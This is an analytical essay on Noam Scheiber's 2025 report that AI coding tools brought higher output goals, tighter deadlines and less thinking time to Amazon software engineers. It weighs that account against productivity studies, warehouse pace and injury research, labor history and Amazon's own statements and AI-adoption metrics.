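# Noam Scheiber's 2025 report that Amazon coders' work had begun to resemble warehouse work

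## What the article reported, and on whose word

*At Amazon, Some Coders Say Their Jobs Have Begun to Resemble Warehouse Work* appeared in The New York Times on 25 May 2025. Noam Scheiber, a labor reporter at the paper, wrote it. His later book, *Mutiny*, follows organizing campaigns often led by college-educated workers, some of them at Amazon warehouses, according to The Nation (2026). Software engineers at Amazon told him that generative AI tools (programs that produce text or code on request) had brought higher targets, tighter deadlines and less time to think. They were thinking of how robots had changed jobs in the company's warehouses, which explains the headline.

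The complaint is an old one in factories, and several terms describe it. A speed-up is an employer's demand for more output per worker in the same time. Work intensification means more effort or attention in each working hour, whether the employer orders it or workers take it on themselves. Deskilling is a change that makes a job require less skill or offer fewer chances to learn it. A speed-up need not bring intensification. If a new tool does all the extra work, an employer can demand twice the output without anyone working harder. Whether work intensifies therefore depends largely on whether the tools save as much labor as managers ask for in return.

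### The engineers' account

Three Amazon engineers, whom Scheiber does not name, said that over the previous year managers had increasingly pushed them to use AI, and that the company had raised its output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. Amazon was also encouraging coders to build AI productivity tools at an upcoming internal hackathon.

Using AI was technically optional, but the engineers said they had little choice if they wanted to keep up with their output goals, which affected their performance reviews. Under such an arrangement, a company doesn't have to require AI, because the goals are hard to meet without it and an engineer who doesn't use it risks falling short at review time.

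Each of the most striking claims comes from a single engineer. One man said that his team was roughly half the size it had been the year before, and that managers expected it to produce about the same amount of code by using AI. An engineer who worked on the website said that a feature used to take a few weeks and now often had to be ready within a few days. He said he could meet these deadlines only by using AI to automate some of the coding and by holding fewer meetings to gather feedback and explore alternatives. Scheiber doesn't make clear whether the two men were the same person. Another engineer, a woman, reported smaller efficiency gains, and teams evidently differed in how heavily they used the tools.

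The claim about features concerns calendar time. If "a few" means three in both cases, the time fell fivefold, from fifteen working days to three. Part of a cut like that can come from less waiting. When a feature would otherwise sit for days until a meeting, dropping the meeting lets it ship sooner even if nobody writes code faster, but the team loses the discussion it would have had there.

Many of Amazon's engineers used an AI coding assistant, which suggests lines of code for a programmer to accept or reject. Amazon had more recently rolled out coding agents, which write large parts of a program on their own from an instruction. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), an agent differs from an assistant in that it "decides which actions to perform and when". One engineer called Amazon's newer tools "scarily good", but the engineers told Scheiber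 that many colleagues were reluctant to use them because the results needed a lot of double-checking and because they wanted more control. Programmers have long done similar checking in code review, where they read a colleague's proposed change before the team accepts it, but the new tools shift the working day from writing code towards reading it.

Other claims concern skill. Managers encouraged engineers to use AI for the one-page memos that propose solutions to software problems, since a tool can now turn scattered thoughts into a rough draft. Engineers also used AI to test the features they built. Testing is tedious, but it had forced them to think deeply about their code, and one engineer told Scheiber that if tools took over such work, junior colleagues might not learn enough to earn a promotion. This fear of deskilling is a forecast, and Scheiber gives no case of a junior engineer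 who had missed a promotion for this reason.

### Katz, Shopify and Google

Lawrence Katz, a labor economist at Harvard, interpreted the account more broadly. "Things look like a speed-up for knowledge workers," he told Scheiber, and he spoke of a sense that employers could "pile on more stuff". He attributed this to a loss of slack, the unmonitored time in a project that a worker can spend on thinking, discussion or rest. Katz said a complicated project used to take a month or two, and nobody could monitor it along the way, but now the employer can monitor the whole thing and the worker can finish it quickly. If he is right, slack can disappear without any manager intending it, because short tasks leave little unmonitored time.

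Katz expected some accomplished programmers to benefit from no longer having to do tedious work. Scheiber wrote that for inexperienced programmers, the change can resemble the shift from artisanal to factory work.

It is hard to judge how reliable this is. Katz was describing preliminary evidence from ongoing research, and Scheiber doesn't name the study or its authors, or say whether Katz was one of them. Readers have no data to check. The remark about monitoring also goes beyond the engineers' accounts, since none of the three mentions closer monitoring in the article. Katz's account is best taken as a well-informed economist's early impression.

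Scheiber also writes briefly about two other companies. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff in a memo that AI use was now "a baseline expectation" and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Scheiber dates the memo to April 2025, but BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the job* dates it to 20 March and adds that Lütke posted it on X because, he said, someone was leaking it. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that Shopify would make new hires only if employees could prove that AI could not do the work, which is the part closest to the story of the halved team. Google announced a companywide hackathon with a category for AI tools that would raise employees' daily productivity, and $10,000 for winning teams. A Google spokesperson said that AI suggests, and developers accept, more than 30% of the company's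 code.

Both companies were clearly pressing their staff to use AI, but neither example involves a higher output goal or a shorter deadline, so they don't support what the engineers said about pace. A letter to shareholders by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, comes closer to supporting it. In the passages Scheiber quotes, Jassy wrote that working faster was essential because competitors would otherwise gain ground, and he cited coding as an activity where AI would "change the norms".

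### The 26% study and the half-sized team

Scheiber cites a paper by researchers at Microsoft and three universities as evidence that AI raises output. They found a gain of more than 25% among programmers using an assistant called Copilot. He does not name the paper, but the description fits *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), which combines three experiments that companies had run for their own purposes. Microsoft began in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers. Accenture followed in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. In the autumn of 2023, an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer gave its developers access in random order over several weeks.

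At that stage Copilot was an autocomplete tool that proposed code as the developer typed. The main measure of output was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, submitted for approval.

Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the invited group signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails the following February. Comparing everyone invited with everyone else would therefore understate the effect on people who used the tool. Cui and colleagues corrected for this by using the random invitation as what economists call an instrument. In essence, they divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in their use of Copilot. As a hypothetical example, if an invitation raised average output by 10% and use by 40 percentage points, the effect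 on a user would be 10% / 0.4 = 25%.

The estimated increases in completed tasks were 27.4% at Microsoft, 17.9% at Accenture and 54.0% at the manufacturer, with standard errors of 12.9, 18.7 and 42.6 points. (A standard error measures how far off an estimate would typically be by chance.) Only the Microsoft result is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Cui and colleagues averaged the three, weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error, which gives Microsoft's trial about 64% of the weight. The result for all 4,867 developers is a 26.08% increase, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a conventional 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* has since appeared in *Management Science* with the same headline figure. Another trial at Accenture failed when a layoff affected 42% of its participants. Including it, with a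 cautious guess at who had used Copilot, lowers the combined estimate to 21.3%.

Newer employees seemed to gain most. At Microsoft, developers with shorter tenure raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, against 8% to 13% for those with longer tenure, although the data are too noisy to rule out chance. This is consistent with the worry about inexperienced programmers, because a count of pull requests doesn't measure what the work is like, and an employer has most reason to raise the goals of the people whose output the tool raises most.

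The figure gives a way to test the story of the halved team. If N engineers used to produce an amount of code Q, then N/2 engineers who owe the same amount must each produce 2Q/N, which is a gain of 100% per head. With a gain of 26% they would produce

0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63

or 63% of the old output. Even at the top of the interval, a 46% gain, they would reach only 73%. A manager who wanted to keep output constant on the strength of a 26% gain could cut a team to 1/1.26, or 79%, of its old size. That is a cut of about a fifth.

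An assistant of the 2022 and 2023 type could not, then, have made up for the loss of half a team. The engineer described what managers expected, and the article gives no figures for what the team delivered. If the team did meet the demand, stronger tools may explain how. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are recorded bundles of code changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. With a 140% gain, half a team would make 1.2 times as many commits as the full team had made before. Yet all of these tools together raised releases of finished software by only 30%,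 which would leave half a team with 65% of the full team's earlier releases. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228%. Whether stronger tools could have been enough therefore depends heavily on how "the same amount of code" was measured, which Scheiber does not specify. The data also run to 2026, while the Amazon engineers were working with the tools of early 2025.

Longer hours could also fill the gap, but hours alone would have to rise by 59%, turning a 40-hour week into about 63 hours. None of the engineers in the article reports such an increase.

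Fewer meetings are a likelier source, since the engineer who built website features said he relied on them. Research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy found a similar shift among open-source developers using Copilot, who did less managerial work and more core work, and did more of it independently. In that case, hours may stay the same, but the work in each hour is more concentrated, which is intensification in the strict sense.

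The remaining possibility is lower quality. A team can hit a numerical goal by checking its work less. The 26% figure would not reveal this, because the researchers never had access to the code, as Walsh points out in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*. Their one indirect measure of quality was the share of compilation attempts that succeeded, which fell by 17% at Accenture and showed no clear change at Microsoft.

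### Three engineers among thousands

Amazon has thousands of software engineers, according to Terkowitz (2026), one of its vice presidents, in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Scheiber reports what three of them said, quoting only the words "scarily good" and paraphrasing the rest. He does not say how he found them, which teams they worked on or how senior they were. Anonymity may have let them speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the size of the halved team. People with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to a labor reporter than people without one.

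The three engineers' accounts get some wider support from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group that presses the company over its carbon emissions and also hears complaints about other matters. Its organizers told Scheiber that they were regularly in touch with several hundred employees, who increasingly discussed the stress of using AI at work. Eliza Pan, a former Amazon employee who represents the group, said the complaints centered on careers and the quality of the work. This makes it less likely that the engineers were unusual. But these employees had already sought out an activist organization, and the organizers did not say how many of them had complained about AI.

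The outside commentators are easier to check. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced his own quotations on his site three days after publication and did not object to them. He was speaking for programmers in general, though, and had no inside knowledge of Amazon. In its replies, as the article reports them, Amazon did not deny that goals had risen or that the team had shrunk.

All this is good evidence that some teams at Amazon went through what the engineers described, since a few honest witnesses are enough to show that. Finding out how common the experience was would take a sample of engineers who weren't picked for their complaints. The headline's wording, "some coders say", stays within what the testimony supports. The engineers described output goals, deadlines and performance reviews, but none described an hourly quota. The hourly rates in the article are for warehouse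 pickers, the workers who take items from the shelves.

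## The case that coding is being sped up as warehouse work was

The warehouse comparison can hold even though coders have no hourly quota, because it is about who benefits when work gets faster. The argument is that when a tool lets workers produce more, the employer raises the output goal until it takes up the extra capacity. Workers then have less slack and less say over how to do the job, since only the fastest method will meet the goal.

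The last step holds only if the goal rises by more than the tool saves, which can easily happen when the tool speeds up only one part of the job. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours writing a feature and another 20 planning, discussing and testing it, and AI cuts the writing to 5. She can now finish a feature in 25 hours without cutting the other work, or 40 / 25 = 1.6 features in the time one used to take. If her manager sees how fast the writing has become and asks for two in that time, she has 20 hours for each. That leaves 15 hours per feature for planning, discussion and testing, a quarter less than before, even though her total hours haven't changed.

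The weakest step in the argument is the rise in the goal. An employer doesn't have to raise the goal because a tool makes work faster, and could instead use the gain to improve the software or let staff keep some of it. Competition pushes employers to raise it, as Jassy told shareholders. But the argument depends on how much goals rose compared with how much time the tools saved, and the only evidence for Amazon's coders is testimony, without before-and-after figures.

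### Robots and pickers

Workers in Amazon's warehouses used to walk miles a day to find stock. Robert Morua, now a senior operations manager, told GeekWire that he walked 20 miles a night as a picker. In a robotics warehouse, the picker stands in one spot and takes items from shelves that robots bring. Scheiber writes that the robots raised the number of items each worker can pick from dozens an hour to hundreds, and that some workers find the job extremely repetitive and physically taxing.

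Amazon told Scheiber that it provides regular breaks and that workers speak well of the robots. It also said that since introducing them it had hired hundreds of thousands of warehouse workers and created many skilled roles. That hiring may not continue. According to Fortune (2025), a later New York Times investigation cited internal plans to automate about 75% of operations, which might let Amazon avoid hiring for some 600,000 future jobs.

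Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, researchers at three universities, studied how robots affected safety using data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries, those that keep people off work, and 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive-motion problems. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting" and better than the old kind, but in some cases they had to pick two to three times as fast, and some burned out or "zoned out".

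The pattern suggests that work can intensify even when a goal rises no faster than the machines allow. The robots took away the walking, and Amazon filled the time with more picking, so workers now reach and twist far more each hour. The excess in minor injuries was largest around Prime Day and the winter holidays. Since the robots are there all year, the pace of work probably matters as well as the equipment.

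Amazon disputes part of this. In an article on robotics and safety, it published 2022 data showing that its robotics sites had lower rates both of injuries that led to lost working time and of all recordable injuries, meaning those that need more than first aid. The lower rate of lost-time injuries agrees with the study, but the lower overall rate is harder to reconcile with it. For a 40% fall in severe injuries to outweigh a 77% rise in the others, severe injuries would need to have been more than about 1.9 times as common as the others to begin with (0.77 / 0.40). The later date of Amazon's data could also explain the difference, if the robotics sites had become safer by 2022.

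### Speed-ups before AI

Scheiber also cites labor history as support. When new technology transformed automaking, meatpacking and secretarial work, employers typically kept the workers but "degraded" the jobs, breaking them into simple tasks that people repeated at speed. Assembly lines replaced small shops of skilled mechanics, and typing pools replaced personal secretaries. The labor historian Jason Resnikoff told Scheiber that workers complained of "speedup, work intensification and work degradation".

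The speed-up also spurred the strike of 1936, when General Motors workers demanded recognition of their union, the United Auto Workers. The historian Sidney Fine wrote that the typical worker felt he was not free "to set the pace of his work" or to decide how to do it. The Amazon engineer who built website features had lost some of both freedoms because of shorter deadlines and fewer meetings to explore alternatives. Scheiber saw no rush among Amazon's coders to form a union.

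These cases show that employers have often used machines in this way, but they were chosen because the speed-up happened, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails to happen. Programming is a useful case because people predicted its degradation half a century ago. Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers gain control by separating the planning of work from its execution, and he saw the same division emerging in computer work. The sociologist Philip Kraft applied the idea at length in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). He thought managers were using structured programming, a discipline of building programs from standard parts, to split the job among less skilled people who would be easier to replace.

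In *Industry and Labour* (1977), the economist Andrew Friedman replied to Braverman that close control is only one way to manage people. He argued that employers often do better by giving workers discretion and relying on them to use it well, which he called responsible autonomy. That strategy is plausible for work as hard to supervise as programming, and later events fit Friedman's argument better than Kraft's. Structured programming became ordinary practice, and programmers kept a good deal of freedom. Amazon's engineers could complain of losing time to explore alternatives only because they had recently had some. But structured programming still needed a person to write each part, and coding agents don't, so Kraft's failed forecast is weak reassurance about the present tools.

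### How Amazon sets the pace in its warehouses

The most detailed account of pace in the warehouses is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, which Bernie Sanders then chaired. The staff wrote as open critics of Amazon, and most of the 135 people they interviewed were workers who had come forward with complaints. But they also had photographs, internal documents and letters from Amazon's lawyers, which makes their description of the system more reliable than complaints alone would be.

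The basic measure is the rate, or tasks per hour. One picker in a robotics warehouse told the staff that Amazon expected 450 items an hour, and three others said 350, which leaves about eight to ten seconds per item. Amazon also tracks the seconds between scans. One worker had a timer at his station that restarted with each scan, and he had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including time spent in the restroom or waiting for a broken machine. Amazon records idle time as well. One employee attributed 48 idle minutes to several restroom trips. Amazon excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning for the other 34.

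Managers follow these numbers on dashboards, and in at least several facilities they must speak to the slowest workers every shift. Many stations also have games that move faster as the worker does. According to an internal auditing system, the games raised productivity by 20% over time, although Amazon says they are optional and denies that they are meant to make people work faster.

Whether all this amounts to a quota is disputed. In 2024 California's labor commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses, under a law that requires employers to give workers written notice of any quota. Amazon appealed. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2024) and other outlets that "we don't have fixed quotas" and that the company evaluates individuals in relation to how the whole site is doing. García-Brower said, as SHRM reported, that such a peer-to-peer system was exactly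 what the law was meant to prevent.

Amazon told Senate staff that it compares warehouse workers with others doing the same job at the same site, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline, though it rarely dismisses anyone. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon said it bases expectations on what a site's team achieves in a given week, and so asks only for what the vast majority have shown they can do. But because there is always a slowest 5%, the standard rises when workers speed up, even if no manager raises it. If everyone becomes 20% faster, a speed that was safe last month can bring a warning this month.

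Amazon has not fully disclosed the details that determine how much pressure this puts on an ordinary worker. In 2020 the system singled out people in the bottom 5% only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less, and the Senate HELP Committee staff could not establish whether that limit still applied. If it did, most pickers would have little to fear from a slow week.

The link from pace to harm is also contested. For *Pain Points*, Gutelius and Pinto (2023) surveyed warehouse workers about work intensity, monitoring and health. According to *New Report*, a summary by their research center, CUED, 1,484 people at 451 facilities responded, and 41% reported an injury. The sample is much broader than the Senate's, but the 41% figure alone cannot separate the effect of pace from that of heavy lifting or long shifts.

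But Amazon points out that its rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries became faster. It also cites a Washington state judge who ruled, after six weeks of testimony, that regulators had not shown that its pace of work was hazardous. That ruling survived an appeal and is some evidence in Amazon's favor. The point about deliveries is weaker because Amazon itself attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, which has no bearing on how quickly a picker must work.

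### What Amazon staff said afterwards

In 2025, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the staff group whose organizers had spoken to Scheiber, addressed an open letter to Jassy and his senior team. More than 1,000 employees signed, along with over 4,000 supporters. The *AI Open Letter* lists "higher expected output and shorter timelines" among staff experiences and links those words to Scheiber's article. The signers also drew the warehouse comparison, writing that speed-ups, surveillance, injuries and burnout had hit their logistics coworkers especially hard. They cited the survey by Gutelius and Pinto on injuries and burnout.

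They wanted Amazon to run its data centers on clean energy and to keep its systems from enabling violence, surveillance and mass deportation. People Matters reported that they also asked for an employee-led body with authority over how the company deploys AI and over layoffs or hiring freezes linked to it. Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser told Fortune (2025) that the company was investing in nuclear power and more than 600 renewable projects.

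The comments that individual employees attached to the letter are better evidence than its thousand signatures. Several said that managers were pushing them to adopt AI to meet tighter deadlines, which matches what three anonymous engineers had told Scheiber. The letter covered the climate, democracy and jobs all at once, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many signers had faced a higher output goal. The signers also cite Scheiber for the claim about output goals, so the letter doesn't independently confirm his article.

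The speed-up argument fails if a tool saves an engineer no time, because a higher goal can't use up time she never gained. She may still be worse off, since she must meet any increase in the goal through her own effort. But her complaint would then be about having to use a tool that doesn't help her, which calls for a different remedy.

Pressure to use AI has also reportedly led some Amazon employees to inflate their use of it, which a warehouse picker could hardly imitate. In May 2026 some employees said that colleagues were giving unnecessary tasks to an in-house agent tool called MeshClaw to increase the number of tokens they used (the units of text by which companies count AI use), according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon shut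 down its internal AI leaderboard over the practice, which has become known as tokenmaxxing. By October the company was telling engineers that using more AI did not necessarily mean doing better work, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

### How far coding resembles picking

Some reactions to Scheiber's article went well beyond what the engineers had said. Landymore wrote in *Amazon Programmers Say What Happened After Turn to AI Was Dark* that their work was coming to resemble the "drudgery" of the warehouses. The newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a project critical of the AI industry, likened Amazon's office work to the "punishing labor" of warehouse staff. The blogger Haldar discussed the factory comparison in *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?* and summed up the engineers' complaint as managers "turning the screws".

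The resemblance is closest in how managers apply pressure. Output goals affect an engineer's performance review, much as a picker's rate can lead to a warning. Amazon also tracks its engineers' use of AI. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that the memo behind Amazon's October guideline recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. That looks a little like the warehouse's focus on its slowest 5%, except that it ranks use of the tools rather than the work done with them.

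Managers measure tool use partly because they have no good count of an engineer's output. A picker's scan records an item that a customer ordered, but a line of code may be valuable, useless or harmful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the same tools can have a very different effect on the amount of code than on the number of finished releases. The lack of a good count protects engineers from anything like a timer that restarts every few seconds, but it also means that a manager who wants to raise the goal has to guess how much time the tools have saved. An overestimate would cut into thinking time, as the speed-up argument predicts.

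Engineers can also resist more easily. They earn several times what a picker does and can better afford to leave, though Amazon's layoffs have probably made that threat less convincing. None of the engineers in the article reported a physical injury. They and the activists talked about stress, careers and the quality of the work. The injury research therefore gives no reason to expect similar harm in coding. The narrower warehouse finding that does apply is that a machine can make a job easier in one respect while the employer makes it more intense in another.

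Warehouse robots took over the walking and left people with the picking, which had always been the point of the job. Coders may have more to lose in this respect, because AI takes over the writing, which many of them enjoy, and leaves them to check the result. Simon Willison, relaying other programmers' objections, told Scheiber that code review is never fun and that with these tools it is "most of the job". Engineers keep some control over timing, because a coding agent waits for an instruction before it starts. In a robotics warehouse the machines bring the next shelf to the picker, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports an expert's claim that they could "dictate the pace of work".

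## The case that the tools relieve programmers of drudgery

Amazon told Scheiber that it considers AI a tool to augment engineers' expertise rather than replace it, and that collaboration and experimentation remain critical. The company said it regularly reviews whether teams have enough staff and may enlarge them if necessary, and that it makes the requirements for promotion clear to employees. Its spokesperson Brad Glasser said Amazon would "continue to adapt how we incorporate Gen AI into our processes", according to *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!*, a blog's copy of the article.

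Amazon's reply about staffing is relevant to the engineer whose team had halved, but a review can find half a team adequate if managers assume that AI makes up the difference. Its reply about collaboration is relevant to the engineer who was holding fewer meetings, but doesn't establish whether his deadlines left time for more. Clear promotion requirements don't help a junior engineer who knows what she has to learn but no longer gets the practice. The article reports no answer from Amazon to the core of the complaint, which is higher output goals and tighter deadlines.

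The company has a better case when it talks about work that engineers are glad to lose.

### Java upgrades and 4,500 developer-years

Scheiber quotes Jassy's claim, made on LinkedIn in August 2024, that AI had saved Amazon "the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years" of upgrading old software. Amazon had been using Amazon Q, its AI assistant for developers, to move Java programs to a newer version of the language, Java 17. According to The Decoder's *Amazon's AI assistant saves 4500 years of development time*, Jassy called such upgrades tedious but crucial, and teams often put them off because they add no new features. He wrote that an upgrade that typically took 50 developer-days now took a few hours. In a longer extract on Willison's blog, Jassy adds that Amazon upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months, and that developers shipped 79% of the generated changes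 without altering them.

The 4,500 years are an estimate of how long the same upgrades would have taken by hand. AWS, the Amazon cloud division that sells the assistant, explains the method in *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*. The company counted the Java dependencies (outside pieces of code that a program relies on) it had migrated and estimated that moving one by hand can take a developer a day or more. At 250 working days a year, 4,500 developer-years come to 1,125,000 days, or 22,500 upgrades at 50 days each. That fits AWS's statement that Amazon had migrated tens of thousands of applications, but it shows only that Amazon's figures agree with each other, since all of them depend on its own estimate of how long the manual work takes.

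Engineers can't have got most of this time back during the upgrades. AWS puts the number of developers at over a thousand, and even 3,000 could work only 1,500 developer-years in six months. The rest is work that teams would have done over later years or kept avoiding. Jassy's other figure, $260 million a year, is the saving from servers that Amazon no longer needed because the upgraded programs ran more efficiently. Upgrading by hand would have brought the same saving, but later.

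The upgrades are still a good example of relief from drudgery. Hardly anyone wants to do them, and a developer can check the result against the old program, since the upgraded one should behave the same way. They are less representative of the work the Amazon engineers described, which included building new website features on short deadlines.

AWS's *How generative AI is transforming developer workflows at Amazon*, by Erin Kraemer and Joe Cudby, extends the argument to everyday work. They reject treating code "like widgets on an assembly line" and say that developers across the industry may spend only one or two hours a day writing it, with "toil" taking up the rest. They report that an AI tool with access to millions of internal documents cut the time Amazon's developers spent waiting for technical answers by more than 450,000 hours. One developer used an AI agent to build a feature in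 two days in Rust, a programming language the developer didn't know. The developer estimated that the work would otherwise have taken five or six weeks, and realistically would not have happened.

The Rust feature is a gain for the developer, who got to try something that had been out of reach. The 450,000 hours of waiting come to an hour a week for 9,000 people over a fifty-week year, but time spent waiting for an answer can also be slack, so whether losing it is a relief depends on what programmers do instead.

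Kraemer and Cudby's figure for writing code also implies a limit on how much time faster coding can save. If writing code takes two hours of an eight-hour day and AI does all of it, a team can do its old work with 75% of its staff. A company can halve a team without asking more of those who remain only if AI also shortens the planning, testing and discussion, where the engineers said they were losing time to think.

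Relief from tedious work doesn't explain why deadlines had to shorten. Jassy's explanation, in his April 2025 letter to shareholders, was pressure from competitors. In an excerpt that Amazon published, he calls the choice between speed and high standards a "false binary" and writes that "speed is a leadership decision". By that account, Amazon's leaders chose the pace that its engineers complained about. Competition is a reasonable motive for a company with strong rivals, but it doesn't settle how much of the time saved by AI the employer should take. Jassy reports in the same letter, which the cloud economist Corey Quinn annotated in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy’s 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (Jassy and Quinn, 2025), that operating income rose by 86% in 2024. Amazon could probably have afforded to let its engineers keep some of the time saved.

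### Programmers who welcome the change

Harper Reed, a programmer who was chief technology officer of Barack Obama's reelection campaign, agreed with the engineers that career advancement could become a problem. But he told Scheiber that people shouldn't be too precious about deeply understanding their code, because they no longer need to understand it to make sure it works. He compared this to a car factory, where it would be "crazy" for people to check every angle now that machines do the work.

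The comparison is weaker than it looks because a coding agent writes something new each time. Once a few doors from a stamping machine pass inspection, inspectors can trust the next thousand, which are meant to be identical. With a coding agent, a good result yesterday is weaker evidence that today's will be good. Tests can replace inspection, but the Amazon engineers were using AI for testing too, and if nobody understands the code or the tests, both can contain the same mistake about what the program should do. According to a Guardian article circulated on the mailing list Nexa, the Financial Times reported in 2026 that Amazon would convene engineers over a "spate of outages", some of them tied to AI coding tools. Amazon blamed an employee rather than AI for one interruption.

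Simon Willison, an enthusiast for the tools, takes seriously the objection that reading code is less fun than writing it. In his blog post about the article, Willison (2025) calls reading other people's code a difficult skill and says he needed about 15 years to get over his dislike of it. He most values the tools for rapid prototyping, for which he called them "a gift from heaven". He can now make a prototype in under ten minutes, and he likes to bring half-finished ones to meetings because people talk much more productively when they have something concrete to look at. GeekWire reported that Swami Sivasubramanian, an AWS vice president, noticed something similar at Amazon in 2025, when new coding tools made it easier for his teams to build a working demo than to write a document about it.

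However, the benefit Willison describes depends on the meeting. An engineer who cuts meetings to make a deadline can produce the prototype just as fast, but loses the conversation that made it worth having. Willison also had 15 years of experience to prepare him for a job that now consists largely of reading, which makes the worry about junior engineers harder to dismiss.

Haldar's reply to the factory comparison is more historical. He accepts that programmers now feel pressures long familiar in factories, but points out that people in their field have wanted to industrialize it since its beginnings. At the 1968 NATO conference that coined the term "software engineering", Doug McIlroy complained that the software industry was "not industrialized" and called for catalogs of interchangeable parts. Haldar links this ambition to Taylorism, a doctrine of factory management that he reduces to measuring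 everything and separating thinking from doing. In his view, compilers (which translate a program into instructions for the machine), high-level languages and more elaborate code editors all moved programming in that direction before AI did. Programmers also complained that the editors were taking away their craft. He traces the recurring quarrel to the difference between operating a machine to reach a defined end and expressing oneself.

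This is persuasive as a history of the complaint about craft. The complaint about pace is different, because McIlroy wanted better parts, and a programmer with a catalog of parts can still take her time over the design. Coding agents could even let engineers do the planning in Taylor's division between planning and execution, while the agents carry out the plans. But this only helps engineers whose managers leave them time to plan.

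### Job cuts and higher goals

Less than a month after Scheiber's article, Jassy told staff in a company-wide email that he expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce". He added that those who embraced the change and became conversant in AI would be "well-positioned", according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy prepares Amazon for an era of AI cost cutting* (2025). The email makes the reassurance about staffing reviews less comforting, but it doesn't strictly contradict what Amazon had told Scheiber, because a tool can augment each engineer's expertise while the company employs fewer engineers.

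Between October 2025 and January 2026 Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs, nearly 10% of its corporate staff according to the Guardian article on Nexa. The company's account of AI's role shifted. When it announced the first 14,000 cuts in October, Jassy said that they were about culture and that AI was not the reason "right now" (Wondrasek, 2025, *Amazon’s AI-Driven Restructuring and What CTOs Can Learn*). The cuts were supposed to remove layers of management that slowed decisions. His statement and the June email could both be true, since the email was a forecast, but an outsider cannot tell from them how many jobs went because AI had made the work unnecessary. For the people who stayed, the reason matters less than whether their work shrank along with their teams.

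When Jassy announced the Java savings in 2024, the blog post *Andy Jassy on using generative AI in software development at Amazon* welcomed the end of a job that nobody wanted. It also predicted that "dumb companies" would use such savings as an excuse to cut jobs, while smart ones would use them to build things that matter. Amazon seems to have wanted to do both. PPC Land's *Amazon HR chief wrote 100,000 lines of code after cutting 30,000 jobs* reports that the company's head of human resources, Beth Galetti, who began her career as a software developer, returned to programming.

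Business Insider obtained an internal document showing that Amazon's retail division was tracking more than 2,100 engineering teams, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026). The division counted the number of changes put into use per engineer each week. It wanted 80% of the teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, and about 60% had by February. It was also pushing some teams to triple their code output and expected at least 25 to increase theirs tenfold within the year.

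Those 25 are only about 1% of the teams, and a tenfold goal is probably an experiment. The document also dates from a year after the article, so it can't confirm what managers were asking for in May 2025. But it is much better evidence than anonymous testimony that Amazon raises output goals because it expects AI to meet them. The goals are far higher than the 30% rise in software releases that Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured.

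Amazon also tracked AI use. It aimed to have more than 80% of its developers use AI every week, and a leaderboard called Kirorank scored employees on their activity on Kiro, its AI platform for developers. Some employees tried to climb it by tokenmaxxing, the practice that Ars Technica had reported. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The Miami Herald reported that Amazon closed the leaderboard, which a spokesperson described to Business Insider as an informal tracker created by a group of employees. The tools may still be useful, since people would game a ranking of useful things too. But some employees evidently believed that being seen using AI would help them, which fits what the engineers had said about a technically optional tool.

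### The October 2026 guideline

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers and their managers about a new role guideline, which describes what the company expects of an engineer. Terkowitz introduced it. Amazon's senior engineers had debated how much to include about AI, because earlier guidelines had avoided naming particular technologies. They chose not to define good AI practice, because they expected any definition to look outdated within a year, and focused on an engineer's impact on customers, the business and the team.

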